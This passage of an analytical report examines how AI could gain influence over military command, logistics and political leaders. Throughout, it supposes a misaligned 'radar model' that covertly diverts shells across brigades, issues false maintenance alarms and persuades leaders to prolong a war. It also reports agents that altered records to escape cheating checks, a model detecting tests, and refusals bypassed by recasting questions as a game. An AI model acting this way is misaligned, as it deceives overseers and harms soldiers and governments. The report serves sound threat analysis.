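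People also misread orders and pursue their own interests. The American general Stephen Townsend admitted that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere", according to Joint Base Langley-Eustis. In some ways an AI would be easier to supervise than a lieutenant. An army can run a model through 1,000 simulated bridge crossings before trusting it with a real one, and can record everything the model does.

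But officers can leave a lot out of their orders because they share training, a language and a general idea of what an army is for. A lieutenant who closed the bridge to preserve it would realise the mistake when a queue formed. A language model has been trained on a great deal of writing about armies and may fill the same gaps sensibly, unless it is misaligned.

An officer who abandoned 90 vehicles might also face a court martial, and would have to live with the deaths of people they knew. An army can withdraw or retrain a model, but whether that prospect changes the model's behaviour depends on what it is trying to achieve. In the July incident, many agents wrongly assumed that software would check their records and fail them for cheating, so they researched how to alter the records. People cover up misconduct too, so punishment is an imperfect safeguard with either kind of subordinate.

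Human officers also differ from one another. Suppose ten subordinates receive the same order, and each has a 5 per cent chance of misreading it badly. If their errors are independent, the chance that five or more get it wrong is about 1 in 16,000. If the ten are copies of one model that respond identically, the chance is 1 in 20.

The difference grows if machines pass orders to other machines. Hepworth and colleagues envisage a machine that splits its mission into parts and delegates them to others. In a human chain of command, each officer who receives an order can question it. If every machine in the chain ran the same misaligned model, an order to guard a bridge could become an order to hunt radars as it was passed down, with nobody in between to object.

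## Authority over supplies and transport

A brigade without fuel cannot carry out an order to move, even if it receives the order exactly as issued. Fuel and transport limit how far a unit can go, while ammunition, spare parts and repairs limit how long it can keep fighting. The war with Iran left the United States short of Patriot interceptors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports a CSIS estimate from July that the stock had fallen from 2,200 before the war to fewer than 827. A Patriot crew without interceptors can track an incoming missile but cannot shoot it down. Whoever allocates the remaining interceptors therefore also decides which bases American forces can defend.

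Authority over supply can cover four jobs: forecasting what each unit will need, setting priorities when there isn't enough, ordering stock, and routing deliveries. A forecast can determine the other three jobs if they follow from it automatically, even though it is only an estimate. Walton College's *Predictive Logistics as a Strategic Imperative for Operational Advantage* describes a large retailer whose software predicts demand from sales, weather and local events, and then triggers restocking across thousands of distribution points. An army that copied this arrangement could send one brigade more shells than another without any officer deciding to.

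### Two brigades and 100 shells

Suppose the army fighting the invader has a north brigade and a south brigade, which share 100 shells a day. Each brigade fires 30 shells a day to hold its line and must save 300 before it can attack. Neither has saved any yet. The commander orders both to be ready to attack on day 15.

| Daily split (north–south) | North saves each day | South saves each day | North can attack | South can attack |
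|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 20 | 20 | Day 15 | Day 15 |
| 60–40 | 30 | 10 | Day 10 | Day 30 |
| 70–30 | 40 | 0 | Day 8 | Never |

With a 70–30 split, only the north brigade can attack, even though nobody has changed either brigade's orders. The south brigade now receives 40 per cent fewer shells and needs all of them for defence, so it can't save any for an attack.

If most of the invader's radars were in the north, the model that values destroying radars for its own sake would prefer this split and could justify it by forecasting heavy fighting there. The forecast would then seem correct, because the north brigade would attack and use more shells, while the south brigade would keep firing 30 a day and seem to need no more. A well-meant program that learns from past consumption could make the same mistake.

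The south brigade's supply officer would notice 20 missing shells on the first day. In a larger army, the model could hide the diversion more easily by taking a few shells from each of many brigades instead of all of them from one. If 11 brigades each received 50 shells, it could take two from each of ten brigades and give the eleventh 70. The ten would be ready on day 17 instead of day 15, a delay their officers might blame on bad roads.

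### DART and the Gulf War

American planners were using AI to organise transport long before the current debate about autonomous weapons. DARPA had started the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) as a testbed for planning software. In autumn 1990, as American forces built up in Saudi Arabia after Iraq invaded Kuwait, its developers rushed to turn it into a working tool. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) reports that planners at the U.S. Transportation Command and European Command used it that winter.

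A deployment plan relies on a large database of what has to move, from where to where, and when. On the older systems, creating or changing this database often took longer than the crisis lasted. With DART, planners could see the movements on a map, edit them, and run a model to check whether the ships, aircraft and ports could handle them. Berliner and colleagues, who helped build DART and so had a reason to praise it, say this cut the time between running a simulation and acting on its results from days to minutes. Hedberg (2002) reports a bigger claim by DARPA's director at the time, that DART had repaid 30 years of the agency's spending on AI within a few months.

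People wrote and changed the plans for what to send, and DART only estimated whether transport could carry them out. But a commander is unlikely to choose a plan if the software shows the tanks arriving too late. DART's users could also edit the assumed capacity of ports and aircraft, so a wrong number might have made a good plan look impossible.

The airlift had its own scheduling software, ADANS. According to *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift*, the Military Airlift Command averaged more than 100 missions a day during the war. A typical mission was a three-day round trip through seven or more airfields, so about 300 missions were under way at any time. People could check any single mission, but checking by hand whether the whole schedule favoured the right units would have been very hard.

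### Predictive logistics in the U.S. Army

Predictive logistics means using data to send supplies before a unit runs short or asks for them. The U.S. Army's *Predictive Logistics in Data-Driven Sustainment* calls it the priority in the Army's work on supply systems. According to *NGC2 at the Tactical Edge* (Olsen, 2026), the Army's manual on the subject treats it as a "doctrinal imperative". Soldiers have experimented with real-time data on the Army's new command network, NGC2.

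Practice is well behind doctrine. Platz and Smith (2025), in *Army Sustainment Enterprise's Delayed Approach to Data Modernization*, wrote that AI would not reach the Army's front-line supply units until the service had a clear data strategy. In May 2026 the Army Applications Laboratory (2026) was still looking for companies to fix a basic problem. Units reported their fuel, ammunition and water by hand, and late, so logistics units had to react to needs instead of predicting them. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that month that the Army was testing AI tools to track supplies. Software can't forecast what a brigade will need without data on what it already has, so the Army was probably still far from letting software send shells forward by itself.

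Prediction has had clearer successes in repair. Sensors on an Apache helicopter detected a gearbox fault that might have caused a failure within hours, according to Federal Times' *Predictive maintenance works. Why isn’t the military using it more?* Such monitoring may have helped the Army avoid four costly or potentially fatal crashes, including this one. But the services have been slow to adopt it, partly because mechanics are overworked and sometimes reluctant to learn a new system. GAO's *Military Readiness*, a 2022 audit, made 16 recommendations.

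Warnings like the one about the gearbox also give software some power over which aircraft fly. No sensible commander would send up a helicopter with a suspect gearbox, so a misaligned program could keep a squadron on the ground with a series of false alarms. But mechanics who opened the gearboxes and found nothing wrong would eventually stop trusting the warnings.

### Maven's move into supply

Maven began with drone video, but its uses now include logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budget data. ExecutiveGov reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, described this expansion in September 2026 and said the war with Iran had shown the need for a better view of munitions stocks. He was describing software for seeing and analysing data, which has much less authority than software that orders missiles or chooses which base receives them. A wrong stock figure could still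 influence both decisions.

Other Pentagon projects may go further. In *Written Statement for the Record*, his testimony to Congress in May, Stanley (2026) mentioned a Joint Sustainment Decision Tool at Indo-Pacific Command, which he called "an AI-native decision layer for sustainment and risk". That description could fit anything from a ranked list of shortages to a program that decides who gets fuel. He also said that the War Data Platform, which the Pentagon wants to be the "single source of truth" for warfighting and intelligence, had begun sharing data in both directions with systems including GATES, which handles air cargo and passengers. An AI with permission to change the cargo records, not just read them, might be able to divert spare parts.

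### Ukraine's points for equipment

In Ukraine, some supplies go to the units with the best results. Under a programme called Army of Drones Bonus, or ePoints, units earn points for verified strikes and exchange them for drones, jammers and ground robots. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *How the military can obtain equipment through DOT-Chain Defence* sets out the procedure:

1. A unit uploads video and photographs of a strike to Delta.
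2. Once officials have verified the strike, the unit's points appear in Brave1 Market, an online catalogue.
3. An authorised soldier chooses the equipment and confirms the order.
4. The manufacturer delivers it, after about ten days on average, and both sides sign for it.

By November 2026 the catalogue had 1,800 items and units had ordered more than $2 billion of equipment from it (Mukhina, 2026, *What do front-line units pick most from Ukraine’s unique 1,800-item weapons store?*). Some of this was probably bought with money rather than points. Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026) equates the National Guard's 1.7 million points with $195 million, or about $115 per point. A unit earns 40 points for destroying a tank and 12 for a Russian casualty (Petrov, *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement*).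 At that rate, it can buy about $4,600 of equipment for a tank and about $1,400 for a casualty.

The officials who set the point values influence what crews attack without giving them orders. "When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes," Mykhailo Fedorov, now the defence minister, says in the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. At the time, a dead soldier was worth six points and a tank 40. A casualty now earns 12, so a tank is worth just over three casualties instead of nearly seven.

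It is hard to tell how much difference this made. Ukraine counted over 18,000 Russian soldiers killed by drones in September 2025, when it doubled the reward, according to Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program* (2025). The count for March 2026, which included the severely wounded, was more than 35,300. But Russian forces had also pulled their equipment back and were relying more on small groups of infantry, the head of Brave1 told The Washington Post in *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). Drone crews would therefore have hit more soldiers and fewer tanks even if the points had stayed the same.

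Points also affect which units can fight well later. In May, according to Petrov's figures, one special operations centre earned 11 per cent of all the points awarded. It could spend them on more drones, which would help it earn more points. Ukraine limits this effect by supplying the equipment bought with points in addition to what units receive centrally, so a unit with no points still gets drones.

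Rewards can also encourage the wrong behavior when everyone involved is human. A soldier who gave his name as Dymytro complained to the BBC that units spent too much time claiming credit for each other's hits, and sometimes attacked already disabled vehicles to earn points.

Software runs the accounts and tracks the orders, but people make most of the decisions. Officials set the point values, analysts in Kyiv check the videos, and soldiers choose what to buy. The ministry is most likely to be tempted to automate the checking. Units hit over 151,200 targets in March 2026, according to *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026), and each claim needs at least two videos, which comes to nearly 10,000 videos a day. A program that checked them would help decide which brigades received more drones, even though it would appear only to recognise images.

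### How much power supply would give a misaligned system

The Ukrainian programme is evidence that people can steer a war through supply rules. That a misaligned AI would also do this is an inference from that evidence and from calculations about scarce shells, since none of these cases involves an AI pursuing its own aims.

The inference is plausible partly because supply software attracts little scrutiny, and the Pentagon's senior review for autonomous weapons does not cover it. People expect deliveries to be late and forecasts to be wrong, so a deliberate error would not stand out among the many accidental ones. Such software can also stay in use for a long time. BBN, which helped to build DART more than 30 years ago and is now part of RTX, still supplies Transportation Command. Two of its planning programs are programs of record there, though they may have little in common with DART.

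The strongest check is that soldiers know when they have run out of something. The south brigade's officers could call headquarters, which would find their commander's complaints hard to ignore. They would know about their own shortage but not its cause, so someone would have to compare deliveries across the army. Automation could weaken this check. The U.S. Army's *Automating Reporting for Better AI* describes a possible system in which sensors replace the first layer of human reporting and parts move forward as demand changes. Sensors would probably be more accurate than tired soldiers filling in forms. But if the program that allocates the shells also processes the sensor data, the army should have someone count the crates at a few depots by hand.

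Existing stocks delay the effects of a change in supply. If the south brigade had started with 300 shells in store, it could have attacked on day 15 under any of the three splits. Control over supply is therefore less useful for seizing power suddenly than for influencing a long war. Some errors also take years to correct. A commander can redirect tomorrow's lorries to the south brigade, but CSIS expected rebuilding the stocks of Patriot interceptors to take at least three years. If officials ordered too few because of a false forecast and discovered the error a year later, they would still have to wait for the missing missiles to be built.

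A misaligned program would also need people to move the goods, because it cannot drive a lorry itself. Drivers are a weaker safeguard than aircrews, however, because a crate of shells bound for the wrong brigade looks like any other crate. Robots may also take over some of the drivers' work. Ukraine already awards points for supply runs and evacuations by robots, according to *Military has ordered over 590,000 UAVs through Brave1 Market* (2026).

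In a coup of the kind Forethought describes, a program that controlled fuel might help to keep loyal brigades from intervening by leaving them short, and their drivers and depot staff would not need to know about the plot. But it would have to start weeks ahead, because a brigade stationed 50 kilometres from the capital could still drive there if its vehicles were already fuelled. During those weeks, someone might ask why the brigades were running short.

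## AI advisers to political and strategic leaders

An AI adviser to a head of government can influence decisions about whether to fight, which aims to pursue, when to escalate and when to stop. Officers lower down have to accept those decisions. The adviser has no forces, moves no supplies and cannot give orders, so its power is limited to influencing the person or small group who decides.

Suppose the model that values destroying radars for its own sake now advises the head of the government that is trying to drive out the invader. When it drafted air tasking orders, it could divert only about 15 of 300 daily sorties. If it persuades her that the air force should destroy the invader's air defences first, planners will follow their orders and send most of the 300 sorties against radars. An officer who compares the plan with the commander's priorities will find that they match. If the invader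 then offers a ceasefire and the model persuades her to fight for another week, the air force will fly 2,100 more sorties. That is nearly seven times as many as the model could divert in a three-week campaign when it drafted the orders.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes goals as a hierarchy in which lower-level goals serve higher-level ones. People can lose control at a lower level but keep it at a higher one, as when an air force loses a squadron to bad software but still cuts the supply route. Controlling every squadron perfectly is much less useful if the government has chosen the wrong aim.

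However, a decision about war or peace also gets more scrutiny than a change to 15 sorties, because a head of government usually hears from ministers, generals, diplomats and allies. An AI adviser's influence therefore depends on both what it recommends and whether anyone follows its advice. Researchers have mostly studied these separately.

### Simulated crises

In the 2024 study *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented nations in a war game. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine*, a study by Max Lamparth and colleagues from the same year, compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models could be more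 aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed. Developers have since released much more capable models.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely inspired by the Cold War. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games. Every turn, both sides assessed the crisis, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one.

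According to Payne, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of all-out nuclear attack. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. No model chose any of the eight concessions available, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 escalated much more in games with a deadline. It rarely reached the level of nuclear use in games without one, and it lost every such game against another model. In games with a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six of eight. Someone who tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. Payne notes that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

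The 95 per cent figure may be too high. Payne's scale ranks a threat of all-out nuclear attack above limited nuclear use, so a game in which one side only made the threat seems to count towards it. The rules also rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. No humans played for comparison, and Payne accepts that 21 games are too few to establish every finding.

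### The same model in different tests

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and Scale AI, asked eight models to advise real countries in 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of which concerned escalation. Each model answered every version of every scenario five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, no model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 per cent of its answers. Models recommended nuclear threats much more often. The share of answers that recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

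The answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent some runs recommended a nuclear option while others did not. A leader who asked the same question twice could be advised to make a nuclear threat the first time and to do something milder the second.

The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. In otherwise identical scenarios, they recommended a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some variation may be appropriate. An earlier CSIS test of general foreign-policy advice, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), found that models often gave China and Russia less escalatory advice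 than the United States and Britain. A model's leanings on one kind of question may therefore poorly predict its leanings on another.

The nuclear benchmark is also limited because it used multiple-choice questions, had no human answers for comparison, and left out options such as private talks or requests for more information.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a scenario designed to make a nuclear strike as tempting as possible. The models advised an invented nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. The prompt said that the leadership expected to win, and a launch guaranteed victory. Several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game.

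These studies used different methods, so none replicates another. But all three of the 2026 studies included GPT-5.2, and its results differed greatly from one study to the next.

| GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|
| Lead an invented state through a long crisis and gain territory (Payne's games) | Reached the level of nuclear use in 64% of its games |
| Pick one of five options for a real state (the CSIS and Scale AI benchmark) | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
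| Advise an invented state that wants to win and faces no retaliation (Touchent's game) | Launched in 93–100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |

The task evidently affects these percentages at least as much as the model does. They don't estimate how often GPT-5.2 would recommend a nuclear strike to a real president, who would have secret intelligence, could ask follow-up questions and would probably not describe the crisis as a game.

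### A tendency to escalate and a hidden aim

An adviser that recommends escalation may be aligned. In Touchent's game, the operators asked for victory and a launch secured it, so a model that launched did what they asked. The advice would be appalling in a real crisis, but the fault would lie at least partly in the instructions.

A restrained model may be the one with aims of its own. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 kept losing the games without a deadline because training had taught it to value avoiding escalation for its own sake. The model could explain why its position was getting worse and still chose restraint. If Payne is right, it put its own preference ahead of the goal of the game. That is closer to misalignment than Touchent's launches are, even though most people would prefer the restrained model as an adviser. Outsiders cannot confirm Payne's explanation without details of how OpenAI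 trained the model.

Counting how often a model recommends force is therefore a poor test for misalignment. The radar model might recommend a ceasefire if the fighting had moved to a region with no radars left. A better test would present pairs of crises that differed only in something the government did not care about, such as the number of radars, and check whether the advice changed, much as the benchmark swapped one country for another. But the testers would first have to guess the model's hidden aim.

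Payne's games do provide evidence that Claude can mislead others, a skill that a misaligned adviser would need. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low, but when it moved to nuclear levels, it usually did more than it had announced. Its opponents could see this record but did not adapt. The rules allowed bluffing, and Claude was misleading an opponent rather than the person it worked for, so this is evidence of ability, not intent.

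### Whether an AI could persuade a leader

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on persuasion. It is a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford, first released in June 2026 and since revised. The study covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI or a human persuader. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to the AI moved by about 14 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people by 8 points, and professional canvassers by 7.

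In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while the canvassers raised it by less than 7.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It sent 294-word replies almost instantly, while human debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. People also seemed unable to tell its true claims from its false ones. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and persuaders who made more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to be accused of making things up.

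A head of government has advisers who disagree with each other and staff who can look things up, whereas these participants heard one side of a question from a stranger and had little reason to check anything. Limiting an AI's advice to one page might remove much of its advantage, but an AI that only matched a champion debater would still be a formidable adviser. Checking its claims would also be slow. The AI made about 37 factual claims in an average conversation, and a staff member who spent ten minutes on each would need more than six hours to verify them.

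Expertise would probably protect a leader only a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, but that would be little help to a leader who had to answer a ceasefire offer the same evening.

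The researchers told the AI to persuade people, so the experiments show only that a model could be good at pushing its own view if it had one, not that it would try to when asked for neutral advice.

### What leaders have said they use

In October 2025 Major General William "Hank" Taylor, who commanded the U.S. Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that he and "Chat", meaning ChatGPT, had become "really close lately". According to Business Insider, he was using AI to help with decisions that affected his organisation and its readiness. He did not say he had asked it whether or where to attack.

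Two months earlier, Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, had told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used ChatGPT and a French rival, Le Chat, for a second opinion. He said he asked them what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. His spokesman said Kristersson did not give the chatbots sensitive security information.

Much of the other public evidence consists of companies' sales claims. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) lists several deals from late 2024. Palantir said that its partnership with Anthropic would help officials make decisions, and Scale AI advertised a version of Meta's Llama model for planning operations and understanding an adversary's vulnerabilities. The article also cites reports that American special forces worked with contractors on software to predict Taliban attacks, which is closer to strategic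 advice but still only a forecast.

There is apparently no public record of a government going to war on a chatbot's recommendation. The nearest case may be one in which a chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship's cargo almost led American forces to board the ship, though that began with an analyst rather than a president. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states (all but Israel and North Korea) have said in some form that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but this commitment still allows their leaders to ask an AI what to do.

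### Better options or weaker judgement

Toni Erskine, of the Australian National University, and Steven Miller, of Harvard's Belfer Center, lead a research project on AI and the decision to go to war. They expect AI to enter that decision in two ways. An automated defence could start a war by itself, for example by responding to a cyber attack, or leaders could consult a decision-support system. They think this more direct involvement is imminent and inevitable.

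Erskine and Miller worry that leaders will mistake a language model's imitation of judgement for actual judgement. The model predicts which symbol is likely to come next, and in their view it neither seeks the truth nor deliberates. A leader who thinks otherwise may defer to it more than automation bias alone would explain. She may also treat it as partly responsible for the outcome, which would make it easier for her to give orders she would otherwise hesitate to give.

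They say they are not worried about AI escaping human control, but their argument supports that concern, because a leader who deferred to a model would give it power whether it was misaligned or merely mistaken. Their description of language models is more open to dispute. Payne's models forecast their opponents' moves, often accurately, and adjusted their plans to match. Whether or not this counts as deliberation, a leader could find the results useful, and a model with its own aims could use the same ability to pursue them.

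The more hopeful case is that AI could correct human errors. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reports the conclusions of a Belfer Center study group on AI in crisis diplomacy. The group expects AI to improve commanders' knowledge of a situation, speed up decisions and reduce mistaken attacks, and it imagines future systems that predict the likelihood and outcome of battles with extreme precision. It also warns that relying too much on AI could cause unintended clashes and leave less time for diplomacy, so the two groups disagree less than their emphasis suggests.

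The study group's best examples come from targeting, where software's answers can be checked against thousands of known cases. Wars and major crises are much rarer. It takes about 200 forecasts to distinguish a forecaster who is right 60 per cent of the time from one who is guessing, and no leader will face 200 crises. A leader would have to judge an AI adviser by its record on other questions, which might not reveal the adviser's aims.

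How a leader uses the model may matter more than how accurate it is. Kristersson's habit of asking it whether to do the complete opposite is one of the safer uses, because it adds an objection to a decision that people are already debating. The objection could still be misleading, but the people whose plan it challenges have a strong reason to check it. A model that writes the first recommendation has much more influence, because everyone else has to argue against it.

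### One model in many offices

Suppose ten ministers and officials each tell the head of government how likely another week of bombing is to succeed. Their honest estimates average 50 per cent, and she will reject the ceasefire only if the average reaches 60. The radar model can raise the estimate of anyone who consults it by 14 points. (That number comes from the persuasion study, which measured agreement and not forecasts, so it is only an illustration.)

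| Officials who consult the model | Average estimate | Her decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.4% | Accept the ceasefire |
| 5 | 57% | Accept the ceasefire |
| 8 | 61.2% | Keep fighting |

One biased adviser among ten makes almost no difference to a head of government's decision, but if eight of the ten rely on the same biased model, its bias determines the decision. She may also be more confident than she should be, because so many people seem to have reached the same view independently. She could give their agreement less weight if every briefing named the model its author had used, but officials may not want to admit that they used one.

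A few models could also end up advising many governments. Mishra and colleagues point out that smaller states can rarely afford to build their own advanced models but can now license them from private companies. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the companies behind persuasive AI could gain influence by deciding which positions their models argue for. A hidden bias in a licensed model would reach the governments using it even if the company had not chosen that bias.

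The model might advise both sides of a war. Suppose the government and the invader would both accept a ceasefire without AI advice, and the model has a 40 per cent chance of dissuading each side it advises. If it advises one side, the war has a 40 per cent chance of continuing. If it advises both and the two attempts are independent, the chance rises to 1 − 0.6², or 64 per cent, because either side can keep the war going alone. A ceasefire requires both sides to agree, so if both meant to fight on and the model had the same 40 per cent chance of persuading each to stop, it would succeed only 16 per cent of the time.

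Two governments that use the same model may get different advice. When the country it advised was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 40 per cent of Touchent's English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Copies of a model may also fail to cooperate. When Claude played itself in Payne's tournament, both sides escalated quickly and the game ended on the seventh turn, while GPT-5.2's game against itself lasted all 40. Each result comes from a single game in which the models had orders to compete. If a misaligned model's goal concerned radars and not which country won, its copies could tell each government that the other was close to collapse. Neither government would be likely to find out, because it would have to show its enemy the advice it had received.

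## Whether autonomy in weapons leads to autonomy in command

An army could let software plan campaigns, allocate supplies or advise its leaders without owning any autonomous weapons. Many people nevertheless expect autonomous weapons to lead to autonomy in command. If they are right, limits on the weapons would also keep people in charge of command. Otherwise, armies could automate command while governments were still negotiating limits on weapons.

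### The stepwise argument

The best-known version comes from Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. He expects a "battlefield singularity", which CNAS's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025) describes as a tipping point at which AI replaces people in much of the military and war becomes too fast for them to follow. In ChinaTalk's *AI and the Future of War*, Scharre credits the idea to Chinese scholars. He thinks the change will take decades. The argument has five steps:

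1. Autonomous weapons make engagements faster and more numerous.
2. People can no longer coordinate them.
3. Armies therefore let software do the coordinating.
4. The software works well, and officers come to trust it.
5. Armies give it wider authority, such as setting priorities or moving forces between fronts.

If each of the five steps had an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, all five would happen only 33 per cent of the time. The 80 per cent is invented to show that a sequence of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. Armies could also reach the fifth step by another route.

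Ukraine's experience partly supports the first step. Terminal guidance reportedly cuts the number of drones needed for each target from eight or nine to one or two, so an army could use it to launch fewer drones. Ukraine has instead attacked more targets, although pilots still fly many of its drones by hand. The step would fail if most armies used better guidance to launch fewer drones.

### Operators for 1,000 drones

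Armies have layers of command because nobody can direct thousands of soldiers at once. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre compared the problem to football, which he said would need a completely different organisation if each side had 100 players and there were 50 balls.

The table shows a test of this for 1,000 drones. The assumptions are that each drone needs a person to answer a question every ten minutes, such as whether a vehicle is a target, and that one supervisor can direct ten people.

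| Drones per operator | Operators | Supervisors above them | Time for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 111 | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 100 | 11 | 1 minute |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 6 seconds |

The commander makes the same decisions in every row: which areas to search, which targets matter most, who gets the remaining drones and when to stop. More autonomous drones need fewer operators, which makes these decisions easier to pass on. A commander can brief ten operators in one room but needs 110 other supervisors to direct 1,000.

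So people would lose control of individual strikes, since nobody can examine a target properly in six seconds, but they could still coordinate the groups. The argument is stronger if the army keeps all 1,000 operators and gives each of them 100 drones, because the same 111 supervisors would then have to keep up with 100,000 drones. If a small staff directed a force of that size well in an exercise, that would refute the second step of the argument. DARPA's OFFSET trial was far smaller and involved no enemy fire.

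Even a commander who cannot keep up could avoid automating command, for example by giving each group of drones its own valley so that the groups hardly needed to coordinate. But drones might then sit idle in one valley while the enemy broke through in the next. Scharre expects competition to discourage such compromises. He quotes Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made worse decisions but made them faster. Scharre compares this competition to stock markets, where algorithms trade in milliseconds, although war has no equivalent of the exchanges that halt trading when prices swing too violently.

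The Pentagon's contest for an "orchestrator" to run a whole fleet suggests that the third step has begun. If an army fielded large swarms for years, had officers divide the work among them, and did not lose to a faster enemy, that would be good evidence against the third step.

### Trust and wider authority

Crews can come to trust drones quickly, because they usually see whether a drone hit its target. Planning and warning systems are much harder to check. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built VRYAN, a system meant to predict a surprise American attack from signs such as growing stocks in blood banks. According to Scharre, the KGB judged its agents by the information they brought in, so the agents filed bogus reports. He points out that even with good data, nobody has a reliable way to measure how well such a system works.

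An officer who has watched a drone's guidance succeed 100 times therefore has little reason to trust a campaign plan from different software, though some officers may trust it anyway. Formal tests can also mislead officers. CNAS reports that in some alignment tests, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated over 80 per cent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with under 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic inhibited the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. Officers could thus come to trust software that does not deserve it. A survey could refute the fourth step by showing that units with successful drone software trusted planning software no more than other units did.

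The last step has the least historical support. Scharre notes that countries have had automated air and missile defences since at least the 1980s, but have rarely used the automatic modes in conflicts and have kept them to a very narrow role. The Phalanx gun has been able to fire by itself for some 40 years, and this has not led navies to let software decide where their fleets sail.

A swarm might be different, because software that divides tasks among ten drones already does what a headquarters does, on a small scale. Extending it to 100 groups might require only a change of settings. But somebody would still have to approve that change, and armies have been cautious about approving such changes in the past.

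### Separate development

A rival account is that weapons and command are being automated separately. Small drones mostly run image-recognition models on cheap chips, while planning tools increasingly use large language models. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires senior review of many autonomous weapons but not of planning software. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request for its autonomous warfare group was also about 36 times its request for wider access to Maven.

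The separation is incomplete because the Pentagon's AI office oversees Maven and also chose the companies for a Swarm Forge demonstration. Success with one could therefore influence its officials' decisions about the other.

Autonomy in command may even come before autonomy in weapons. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article on the history and economics of military automation, argues that AI works best where an organisation has standard procedures, plentiful data and clear goals. Logistics, personnel and intelligence analysis meet these conditions much better than combat does. The article describes AI as a less expensive way to make predictions, and says people must still judge how much the predicted outcomes matter. For example, a forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much someone minds getting wet. The article therefore argues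 that AI will make armies more dependent on people, who have to supply the data, repair the systems and settle arguments about aims.

The 18th Airborne Corps seems to be a counterexample, since Maven reportedly let it do its targeting with about a hundredth of the staff. But that figure doesn't count the people who build Maven and maintain its data. The article's view of AI as prediction is more dated, because agents now carry out long tasks by themselves, though its point about data still applies to them.

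Faster command is also useful to an army with no autonomous weapons. In *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare*, Scharre describes Iraqi commanders who located American troops but reacted only after the troops had moved on. Armies therefore have a reason to automate headquarters work whether or not they automate their weapons.

### SAGE

The United States automated part of its air-defence command in the 1950s. The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) was a network of radars and computers for stopping Soviet bombers. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which grew out of the project, dates the start of SAGE to 1951 and its first operational computer to July 1958. By 1963 SAGE had 24 direction centres, each responsible for one region, and three combat centres that allocated weapons across several regions.

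Radars sent their data to a direction centre by telephone line. The centre's computer combined the data into tracks, calculated where fighters could meet the bombers, and sent guidance to aircraft and missiles. In one early test, a computer steered a B-26 through its autopilot until the pilot saw the target. The autopilot then completed the interception.

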